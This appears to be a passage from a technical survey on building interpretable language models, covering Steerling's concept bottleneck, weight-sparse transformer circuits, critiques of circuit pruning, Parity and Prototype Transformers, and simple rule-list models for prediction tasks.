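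### A sum just before the output

In Steerling, two small networks read the hidden state $h$ before it reaches the output weights. One gives each of the 33,732 known concepts an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1. The other does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model has to discover for itself. Every concept has a learned direction, $K_i$ or $U_j$, and the layer adds up the active ones:

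$$\bar h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of $h$ after subtracting both sums. In the later versions of the model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can be active at a time. Because the output weights only multiply and add, the logit for any token also splits into known, unknown and residual parts.

Training combines four losses. The first is the ordinary one for predicting masked tokens. The second compares the activations with the Atlas labels, which say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk without saying where. The program therefore computes the chance that the concept appears at least once:

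$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

If the activations for "consumer debt" on three masked tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Training pushes this number towards 1 if the chunk has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. The third loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correctly labelled concepts don't capture, which shrinks the residual. The fourth loss increases when the known and unknown parts rise and fall together.

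Madsen and colleagues also borrowed a remedy for leakage from Koh's team. Early in training, the layer uses the true labels in place of the predicted activations, then uses them less and less often until it relies only on its own predictions. In a smaller test model, phasing out the true labels completely during the main training run left the match between concepts and their names at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the layer kept using the labels half the time.

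But once the model is in use, there are no true labels, and an activation can again take any value between 0 and 1. The fourth loss doesn't prevent leakage either. If "consumer debt" also carried information about lateness, and no unknown concept did, the two parts would still look independent.

### A trained meaning for "absent"

Steerling's masks also help with input attribution, where a token is hidden to see how the output changes. An ordinary language model may react to the blank itself, but Steerling was trained on masked text throughout, so a mask only signals that the token is missing. During instruction training, the team also masked tokens in the user's messages so that these tests would be valid for prompts.

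A tester could mask "94%" and record the change in the logit. Madsen and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The model was trained only on the two ends of the straight path from the mask's vector to the token's, and the points between them aren't tokens, though Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states the model was trained on. Integrated gradients is also one of the methods covered by the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau's team, so its scores need checking against real masking. Even real masking, like occlusion, will make "94%" look less important if the file also contains "close to the limit".

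### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define a model as inherently interpretable for a particular kind of explanation if its training produces models that meet five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | How Steerling tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output | The concept layer lies between the transformer and the output |
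| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change to within a tolerance $\xi$ | The logit is a plain sum |
| Validity | Training covered the kind of change used in the test | Training includes masked tokens and, later, edited concepts |
| Interpretation | Each description fits what its variable encodes | Atlas labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a share $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | The loss that shrinks the residual |

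The first three conditions make an explanation causally faithful, and the last two make its words accurate. Leakage violates the fourth condition but not the first three. The definition is useful because people can test each condition separately, and Steerling does much better on some than on others.

Agreement is the easiest for Steerling to achieve. Suppose it is writing the refusal letter, and the concept "consumer debt" contributes 1.9 to a logit of 4.0 for "balances". Setting that concept's activation to zero in the final sum lowers the logit to exactly 2.1.

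However, the three parts always add up to the original $h$, even if the concepts are chosen at random, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss. The output weights therefore receive the same numbers as they would without the concept layer. The error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs guaranteed a perfect match in the same way. Editing a concept has an effect only because the program keeps the old residual. If it recalculated the residual after the edit, the new one would cancel the change.

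### How much of the logit has a name?

The sum is therefore informative only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues measure the first with a score called concept contribution:

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

Here are three invented ways for the logit of "balances" to reach 4.0.

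| Known concepts | Unknown concepts | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.90 |
| 10.0 | −6.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.98 |

In the first row, named concepts supply 65 percent of the logit. In the second they supply only 25 percent, yet the score is still 0.90, because unknown concepts count as much as known ones toward the score. Researchers can study an unknown concept and name it, but the name would be a post-hoc label, like those on an autoencoder's features. The third row has the best score even though its known and unknown parts mostly cancel each other out.

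Steerling scored 0.876 after mid-training, a shorter second round of training on a better mix of text, so the residual made up about an eighth of the total on average. The score does not mean that words explain 87.6 percent of an output.

| Measure | After main training | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concepts and names (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
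| Overlap of known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The last column matters most to a lender, who needs a model that follows instructions. That version has the smallest residual but also the most overlap between what the named and unnamed concepts represent. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the concepts in an answer may differ more from those in the preceding text than in ordinary documents, which would make them harder to predict.

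It is also unclear how much the model needs its residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model made little difference on several benchmarks. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design without a residual that performed almost as well as an ordinary model. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the team later trained without a residual did much worse than one with a residual, scoring about 31 percent instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a passage.

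One possible reason is that the later design stores its unknown concepts in compressed form. In Steerling, all 101,196 of them lie within 256 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, so together they can't reproduce most of what the known concepts leave over. The compression also complicates a claim by Madsen and colleagues that the concept layer avoids superposition. Each concept has its own activation, so recovering it doesn't require an autoencoder. But roughly 135,000 concept directions in 4,096 dimensions must overlap, and the model reports only one of many combinations of concepts that would produce nearly the same sum.

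### Do the names fit?

To test whether the library makes sense to people, Madsen and colleagues showed nine annotators word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. Each list contained words that are unusually common in chunks labelled with that concept. The annotators judged the list to be a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses, borderline in 27 percent and incoherent in 17 percent.

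Eight annotators then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the annotators weren't approving every plausible-sounding name. Mistral seems at least as good as people at naming these lists. The team acknowledges that these results support the naming method in general but don't validate each of the 33,732 concepts.

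A bigger gap is that the annotators judged only the library. The interpretation condition concerns what Steerling's variables encode, but nobody in this study examined when Steerling activates a concept, so a well-named concept could still leak.

The score of 3.77 does come from the trained model. It measures how well the tokens that a concept's direction promotes most strongly fit the concept's name. For "academic publishers", tokens such as "Wiley" and "ISBN" would fit well. A rating of 3 means that many of the tokens are off topic, and 4 means that only a few are. Mistral again produced the ratings, and it also named the concepts, so any weakness it has could affect both. Having people rate the same token lists would be an easy and useful check.

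Madsen and colleagues also report a concept loss of 0.002, but a low loss is hard to interpret here because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. The labelling model's held-out test had about eight labels per chunk. At that rate, assigning every concept the same tiny probability, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs gives a more informative figure of 96.2 percent for detecting concepts, which is the chance that the model scores a passage with a concept higher than one without it. The test presumably used Atlas labels as the correct answers, so it shows that Steerling has learned to reproduce the labelling, including its mistakes.

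The four measures tended to improve as the team trained larger versions on more text. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the known and unknown parts separate, while more text mainly improved the match with the names. This is encouraging, because a bigger network might have found more ways around the concepts. The full-sized model still fell a little short of the values predicted from its computing power, with a contribution of 0.876 instead of 0.915 and a name match of 3.77 instead of 3.87. During its training, the name match peaked near 4 in the first third and then slipped, and the overlap between known and unknown parts rose sharply in the last third. In the 2025 experiments, which used a different measure, concept detection stayed flat as models grew.

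### Turning a concept up

If the model really works through its concepts, changing one should change what it writes. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts by steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the hidden state in several of the transformer's layers. Mistral gave each resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The team then combined the averages of the two scores in a way that gives more weight to the lower one.

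| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After its main training, Steerling expressed concepts more strongly when steered than when prompted, but steering made its writing worse. For about a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, the concept layer did not respond at any steering strength the team tried. The team's explanation is that the model had never encountered such an intervention during training, which is a failure of the validity condition.

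They fixed this with four short training rounds during mid-training. In these rounds, they injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating it and for favouring words associated with it. Steering improved, and in a smaller trial the extra training hardly affected benchmark scores. The final combined score is about the same as the earlier model's score when the prompt simply described the concept.

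Training Steerling on injected concepts makes it easier to control but complicates the evidence. If a model has been trained to write about debt whenever someone injects "consumer debt", and it does so, that shows the training worked. It is much weaker evidence of what the concept does when the model activates it without injection. The failures before this training are more informative on that point, and they suggest that a concept can contribute to the final sum even when the layers below do not use its direction.

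Subtracting a concept's direction to suppress it lowers the logits of related tokens but also raises those of tokens that point the opposite way. When the team subtracted the concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They now lower only the logits of tokens that the concept promotes, which works better but is no longer the same as removing the concept from the sum.

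### Similar documents

Steerling also comes with a search tool for its training data. Guide Labs announced that users can trace an output to the training data that drove it, but the later paper claims only that the tool finds documents that resemble the output.

Even the resemblance is measured indirectly. Madsen and colleagues argue that such a search is meaningful when the similarity scores reflect the model's own representations, and that using the model's own encoder guarantees this. Steerling's search tool uses an index of 11 billion vectors from the labelling system, a different model, so a small network must first translate Steerling's internal state into that model's terms.

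The team tested the index by searching for 1,000 chunks already in it, and 96.8 percent appeared in the top ten results for their own search. This shows that the compressed index works, but it doesn't test the translation. The tool may well help a lender find the refusal letters most like its own, but it can't show that the model learned to blame card balances from any of them.

### Below the concept layer

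A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. It compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output, and argues that training the layer to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Its author was working from the release announcement and invited corrections.

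The objection as stated goes too far, because each active concept adds a definite amount to the logit. But the worry is reasonable for the earlier steps. Steerling's transformer has 32 layers, which do nearly all the computation before the concept networks read the hidden state. Because the passage is about debt, the training labels reward the model for activating "consumer debt", so the explanation is the same whether those layers compared the applicant's figures or reproduced a stock reason. Without independent checks, a built-in explanation can be as plausible and as unfaithful as a post-hoc one, which Gao and colleagues list as an open problem for the whole field.

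Most of the concepts are also topics, which seldom explain why a model chose one word over another. Suppose the lender wants to know why the letter says "balances" rather than "late". If "consumer debt" adds 1.9 to the logit for "balances" and 1.8 to the logit for "late", it helps explain why the letter is about borrowing but explains almost nothing about the choice between the two words. To explain that choice, the lender can subtract each concept's contribution to "late" from its contribution to "balances", which Steerling's design makes easy. A named concept will stand out in the result only if the library contains concepts as specific as the lender's question.

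Ismail and colleagues proposed extending the explanation backwards by identifying which input tokens activate a given concept. That would connect the 94 percent figure to "consumer debt" and then to "balances". The link from "consumer debt" to "balances" is exact, but the link from the figure to "consumer debt" again relies on integrated gradients, so it has the weaknesses of post-hoc methods.

One informative experiment would be to train a copy of Steerling with the labels shuffled among the passages. The concept contribution might well stay high, because the unknown concepts could make up for meaningless known ones. That would show that the score doesn't measure whether the concepts match their names. The measured match between concepts and names should fall sharply, and if it didn't, that measure would be useless.

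Madsen and colleagues call their choices first attempts. They fixed the library before training, filled it mostly with topics, labelled whole chunks and tried only one kind of bottleneck. They also stopped at instruction training, without the reinforcement learning that many current models receive. They hope later versions will reward a model for the concepts it uses to decide as well as for what it writes. That would increase the pressure to make the concepts look right, so the forum post's objection would apply more strongly. For now, someone who wants to know how Steerling got from the applicant's file to "consumer debt" has to reverse engineer the 32 layers underneath, as with any other language model.

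## Can the internal computation itself be made readable?

Steerling adds named concepts near the output, while other researchers have redesigned the network's layers, usually by forcing it to use few connections or few neurons at a time. If this works, people could follow a computation from prompt to output without training a second network to interpret the first.

### A warning from 2022

An early attempt changed a single formula. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The usual function treats each neuron separately, whereas theirs, called SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

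$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

In a layer with four neurons, if one neuron alone represents a concept, with inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, its activation is about 3.8, almost the same as its input. If all four share the concept, with inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1, each activation drops to 0.25. Training therefore favors giving concepts their own neurons. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60 percent of the neurons, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

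SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. But rescaling also enlarges the faint, spread-out patterns that SoLU has shrunk, so later layers can still use them. Anyone inspecting the neurons before this step would see these patterns only as weak activations and might ignore them. The team found some evidence that this was happening and warned that SoLU may make some features clearer by hiding others. So a larger share of readable neurons doesn't prove that people can read more of the computation.

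### One weight in a thousand

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the hidden state. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) cut nearly all of these connections in small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as the first half of training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the hidden state.

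The team wrote 20 tasks to test whether this made the models easier to understand. Each task is a choice between two ways of continuing some code. One is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and to follow it with ".add" if it holds a set or "+=" if it holds a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. Their pruning method puts a switch on every node, meaning a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the hidden state. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text. The method adjusts all the switches together to keep task error low with as few nodes as possible. The nodes left on form the circuit, and the nonzero weights between them are its edges.

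The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller for the same error. A circuit could do its task with the rest of the model switched off, and the model did much worse on the task when only the circuit was switched off, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller.

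### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps. At the opening mark, a neuron in the first feed-forward layer detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron records which kind, with a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model has to choose the closing mark.

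Suppose there are four tokens, the detector gives the opening mark a score of 4, and the other tokens score 0. (These numbers are invented.) Attention turns the scores into weights with the softmax, so the opening mark gets

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3} \approx 0.95$$

If the kind is +1, for a double mark, the head delivers about +0.95 to the last position, which raises the logit for a closing double mark. If the kind is −1, it delivers −0.95, and the closing single mark gets the higher logit. This mechanism is enough to do the task almost perfectly.

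The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses only 9 of them, and the others matter for other text. Gao and colleagues think the connections are few enough that somebody could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Only some of the nodes mean the same thing throughout the training data.

### Counting brackets by taking an average

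A more revealing task is closing a list in Python, which takes one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested inside another list. The team found that the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text instead of counting the brackets exactly. One attention head computes this average by giving every token about the same weight. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

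An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. With an invented threshold of 0.15, the method gives these results:

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
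| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Both mistakes occurred in practice. A comment with stray brackets caused an error, and so did very long nested lists, even in the complete model before pruning. The errors tracked the falling average as the lists grew longer. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method, though a different method could have the same weakness.

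This is the study's best result because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs the researchers had not used to find it. A heat map over the brackets would probably have shown that brackets matter, but not that the model would fail to account for them in a longer list.

The explanation is also incomplete. The researchers removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. Their description covers six channels with 283 connections and omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections. They spent about a day on each circuit and interpreted only three of the 20 tasks by hand, which they chose because the tasks looked simple.

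### When the small circuit is the wrong one

A pruning method that rewards small circuits may find one that the full model never uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested this on sparse models trained on simple stories. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although on one of three tasks the advantage was slight and some sparse models had none. Drori then made up a nonsense task where the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", in places where the normal next word is "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

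The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, but with so many nodes available, the method could find a combination that happened to produce the right answers when turned off. Some tests of autoencoders have the same weakness.

Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If every sentence pairs a man with a woman, a circuit can get the right answer by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender of the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model chose correctly for 81 percent of same-gender pairs, but many of the pruned circuits almost never did because they used the second rule. Which rule a circuit used depended on the run's random starting point.

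Pruning even changed what some nodes responded to. One responded to men's names in the full model and to women's names after pruning. Normalisation, which may have let hidden features back in with SoLU, was also part of the problem here. Pruning leaves a weaker signal, which the final normalisation step then enlarges, so a few nodes can have the same effect as many. When Drori froze this rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

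Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero and suspects that using their average values, as the OpenAI team did, would have given more faithful circuits. But with averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. One reader suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes instead of everything outside the circuit at once. Bushnaq's team uses a similar test when it splits weights into pieces.

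This criticism matters more for the figure of 16 than for the bracket circuit. Nobody knows how much smaller the circuits in sparse models would be under a stricter method. The bracket circuit, by contrast, correctly predicted that the complete model would fail on long lists, which an artefact of pruning would have been unlikely to do. Gao and colleagues had themselves said that their circuits fall short of the strictest standard, under which a tester can replace every supposedly irrelevant node with any value it normally takes.

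### Reading one weight at a time

Each circuit explains one task, but the same weight can do different things in different tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable use across all of a model's training text. Their program sets the weight to zero and finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then uses those places to write a short test for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

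The program then checks the test on new text. It restores the weight only where the test applies and measures the share of the damage that this repairs, $r$. It also restores the weight only where the test does not apply, which repairs a share $v$. The score is

$$\text{score} = \min(r,\ 1 - v)$$

For the weight that matters at "import" and "from", $r$ was 100 percent and $v$ was zero, so the description was nearly ideal. A weight passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its test applies to no more than half of all tokens. Without the second rule, the description "it always matters" would pass for every weight.

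| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share a design and training data. On the stricter test, the sparse one has about six times as many readable weights. These percentages come from samples of the nonzero weights in the feed-forward layers. About 98 or 99 percent of the weights are zero by design. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim correctly point out that the zeros are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of all the weights have an explanation, but the zeros didn't need explaining.

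Weights can be more specific than the neurons they feed. The description "detects numbers" is correct but incomplete for one neuron in the OpenAI model, because its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights still have no description that passes. Some of these weights may have a clear use that the program cannot express, because its tests cover only nearby tokens and cannot detect, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. The descriptions that do pass rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none covers a condition that spans more text, such as being inside an unfinished string. They also show when a weight matters but not what it computes. For a refusal letter, knowing that a weight matters at the word "card" would explain little about why the letter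 gives card balances as the reason.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

Sparse models take far more computing than dense ones of equal ability, so the lender almost certainly uses a dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to make a sparse model that is a readable copy of a dense one. They trained it together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' hidden states before every attention and feed-forward step. They also ran mixtures, in which one model did the early steps and the other finished, and trained these to make the same predictions as the dense model.

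With a bridge, a researcher can change something readable in the sparse model and see whether the translated change has the expected effect on the dense one. For code with an opening double quotation mark, the team changed the sparse model's "kind of mark" channel to the value for a single mark. After translation, this sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark. A similar edit to make a line starting with "return" look like one starting with "while" made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

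These are preliminary results for two edits to one four-layer model. They show that the bridge can carry a concept between the models, but not that the dense model computes it in the same way. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features come from another language model, so it can make errors of its own.

The larger obstacle is size. The team could not scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable, and it expects that such models will probably never match the best dense ones. It proposes, among other options, building a bridge only for a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusals. A lender could similarly settle for a bridge that covers refusal letters.

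### Computing a dictionary instead of storing it

A network can also keep nearly all its weights and limit how many features are active at once. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) does this in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each feed-forward step, a bottleneck rewrites the hidden state as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. The bottleneck resembles a sparse autoencoder but is part of the model. The feed-forward step receives only this sum, so it cannot use information that the features leave out. Anthropic's attribution graphs, by contrast, needed error nodes for whatever their transcoders missed.

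A separate dictionary for every layer could take up more memory than the rest of the model. The Parity Transformer avoids this by computing each feature's direction from the feature's number. It writes the number in binary, and a fixed rule chooses some of the binary digits for each coordinate of the direction. The coordinate is positive if the chosen digits contain an even number of ones and negative if they contain an odd number. With four coordinates, features 1 and 2 might come out like this:

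| Digits chosen | Feature 1 (binary 01) | Feature 2 (binary 10) |
|---|---|---|
| First | ½ | −½ |
| Second | −½ | ½ |
| Both | −½ | −½ |
| None | ½ | ½ |

Multiplying the columns entry by entry and adding the results gives −¼ − ¼ + ¼ + ¼ = 0, so the two directions are at right angles. Not every pair can be at right angles when there are more features than dimensions. But for a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, the team's rule can produce about a million directions, and the cosine similarity between any two is at most about 0.06. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the construction, which comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. To avoid scoring every feature, the model scores a first group and then only the features linked to the highest-scoring ones.

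The directions have no meaning before training. Mack and colleagues assume that training will attach concepts to whatever directions are available, as long as the directions hardly overlap. The Parity Transformer learns to compute with the directions it has, whereas the near-random autoencoders fitted almost arbitrary directions to a model that had already been trained.

The team compared its features with two kinds of autoencoder trained on dense models that predicted text about equally well.

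| Test | Parity Transformer | Standard autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Score for descriptions of features | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

A Matryoshka autoencoder learns general features first and then adds finer ones. The Parity Transformer also had almost no absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate because a narrower one activates instead. With absorption, a "debt" feature might not activate whenever a "mortgage" feature did, so a search for debt would miss mortgages.

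Neither row of the table is strong evidence, because random networks and near-random autoencoders can also do well on tests like these. The interventions are better evidence. Switching the model's answer on three well-studied tasks, such as choosing a pronoun to match a name, required editing fewer Parity features than autoencoder features. Turning up a concept with Parity features also did less harm to the text's fluency. But a search chose which features to edit, so some of the successes may be due more to the search than to the features.

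The advantage was smallest on a task that relies heavily on attention, probably because only the feed-forward steps have a bottleneck. Attention still reads the ordinary hidden state, so anything the bottleneck removes can reach other positions through attention. When a bottleneck was also put before attention, the model predicted text about as well, but its features were harder to interpret, so the team left that one out.

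### Eight neurons at a time

The Sparse Transformer, which Korznikov and colleagues used to check autoencoders and transcoders against known neurons, is also an attempt at a readable model. Only eight neurons are active in each layer, so each one has to specialise. A language model described 100 of the neurons, and its descriptions distinguished passages that activate a neuron from other passages 86.6 percent of the time. The figure was 60.5 percent for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. It was 66.7 percent for a dense model with the same number of neurons as the sparse one, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than from extra neurons.

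Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 98 percent. A circuit of eleven neurons is enough to reproduce 95 percent of that probability. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to a hungry character or a name, and the rest promote "eat". Without these neurons, the probability falls to about a fifth of its normal value. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value makes "eat" less likely and words such as "spin" more likely. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and 14 of the 15 circuits needed no more than 50.

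The model already assigned at least 80 percent probability to the next word on these prompts, and the method for finding circuits searches for a small set of neurons while setting the others to zero. Drori's nonsense task is a reason to be careful with circuits found this way. The hunger experiment is more convincing because it changes one neuron according to its meaning and the other verbs respond sensibly.

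Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron took most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons linked to body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. So compression can produce the mixed neurons that the theory of superposition predicts. Large chatbots may not be full of them, though, since this layer learned only to copy another layer, and Cammarata's audit found far less mixing in a much larger model.

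### Making attention readable

The Parity and Sparse Transformers leave attention unchanged, but *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with 32 channels in each layer, each with a learned vector called a prototype. A token writes mostly to the channels whose prototypes it resembles. Each channel keeps a running average of what earlier tokens wrote, and the current token reads from the channels relevant to it. How quickly a channel's average fades shows whether the channel handles the last few words or longer stretches of text.

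Some channels specialise in ideas that people can name. Disrupting a "female" prototype made words such as "women" less likely, disrupting a partly "male" one made them more likely, and disrupting an unrelated one had little effect. A language model rated the prototypes 6.52 out of 10 on average for keeping to one theme, compared with 5.91 for the better set of autoencoder features from an ordinary model. But it also found nearly four unrelated themes per prototype, and Yordanov and colleagues warn against treating the labels as the truth.

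*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) keeps attention but splits the hidden state into two parts. Only attention writes to the first part, and only the feed-forward steps write to the second. The design can also restrict attention heads to exchanging information through a small table of numbers that people can read. Removing the first part harmed the model's predictions almost four times as much as removing the second, so the two serve different functions. The split makes it easier to see where information came from, but not what it means. Most steps also read the sum of both parts, which mixes them again.

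### Do the parts add up?

Researchers explained the model's behaviour by combining the parts of the bracket circuit into a rule, that the model averages over the text, and working out where the rule would fail. Knowing what each part did was not enough, because a researcher could have labelled one node "open bracket" and another "nesting depth" without noticing that long lists would cause trouble.

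That took about a day for a choice between two continuations, and the refusal letter has 150 tokens. If each token had its own circuit of 12 neurons, the median for simple children's stories, the letter would need a list of 1,800 entries. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised the problem of scale in a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the forum post that announced OpenAI's work. He asked how the method would extend to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons.

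Gao and colleagues share some of this concern. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, so people may need AI systems to make sense of them. They also accept that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Their circuit for remembering whether a variable is a set or a string already shows some of this difficulty. One attention head attaches the variable's name to its type, and another looks the type up later. This outline is understandable, but the circuit's individual parts are only partly readable.

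The hopeful view is that large models reuse a limited number of methods. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and both fail on long lists. The OpenAI team would therefore like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and use them as research instruments to learn what to look for in bigger ones. In the forum note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a special model a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits. Mack and colleagues are more ambitious and want models that are both capable and interpretable enough to use directly.

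The lender could judge either approach by the same standard as the bracket circuit. Suppose tracing the word "balances" suggested a rule, for example that the model cites whichever problem comes first in the file. The lender could reverse the order in files the researchers had never used, predict which letters would change, and run the complete model to check. If the predictions held, the rule would be a useful explanation even if most of the network remained unreadable. A clear label for every neuron would not be enough to explain the letters if the researchers still could not predict them.

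## Do interpretable models lose accuracy on ordinary prediction tasks?

The lender needs a language model to write the refusal letter, but not to decide on the loan. It can base that decision on a table of past applicants with a named column for each fact, such as the share of the credit limit in use. Rudin argues that with meaningful columns like these, complex models often predict no better than much simpler ones, and calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Rudin reports working on problems in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box.

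One accurate interpretable model is enough to show that the trade-off isn't necessary. The lender needs the stronger claim that, if it looks for an interpretable model of its own data, it will probably find one about as accurate as the best black box.

### Rules, points and curves

The most compact of these models is a rule list. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

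1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

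If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

On the Broward County data, the rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, the proprietary score that ProPublica investigated, which uses more than 130 factors. The list could still be less accurate than the best machine learning model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. But Rudin cites other studies in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. Short lists are also less exposed to data-entry errors, an advantage that benchmarks don't measure. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries.

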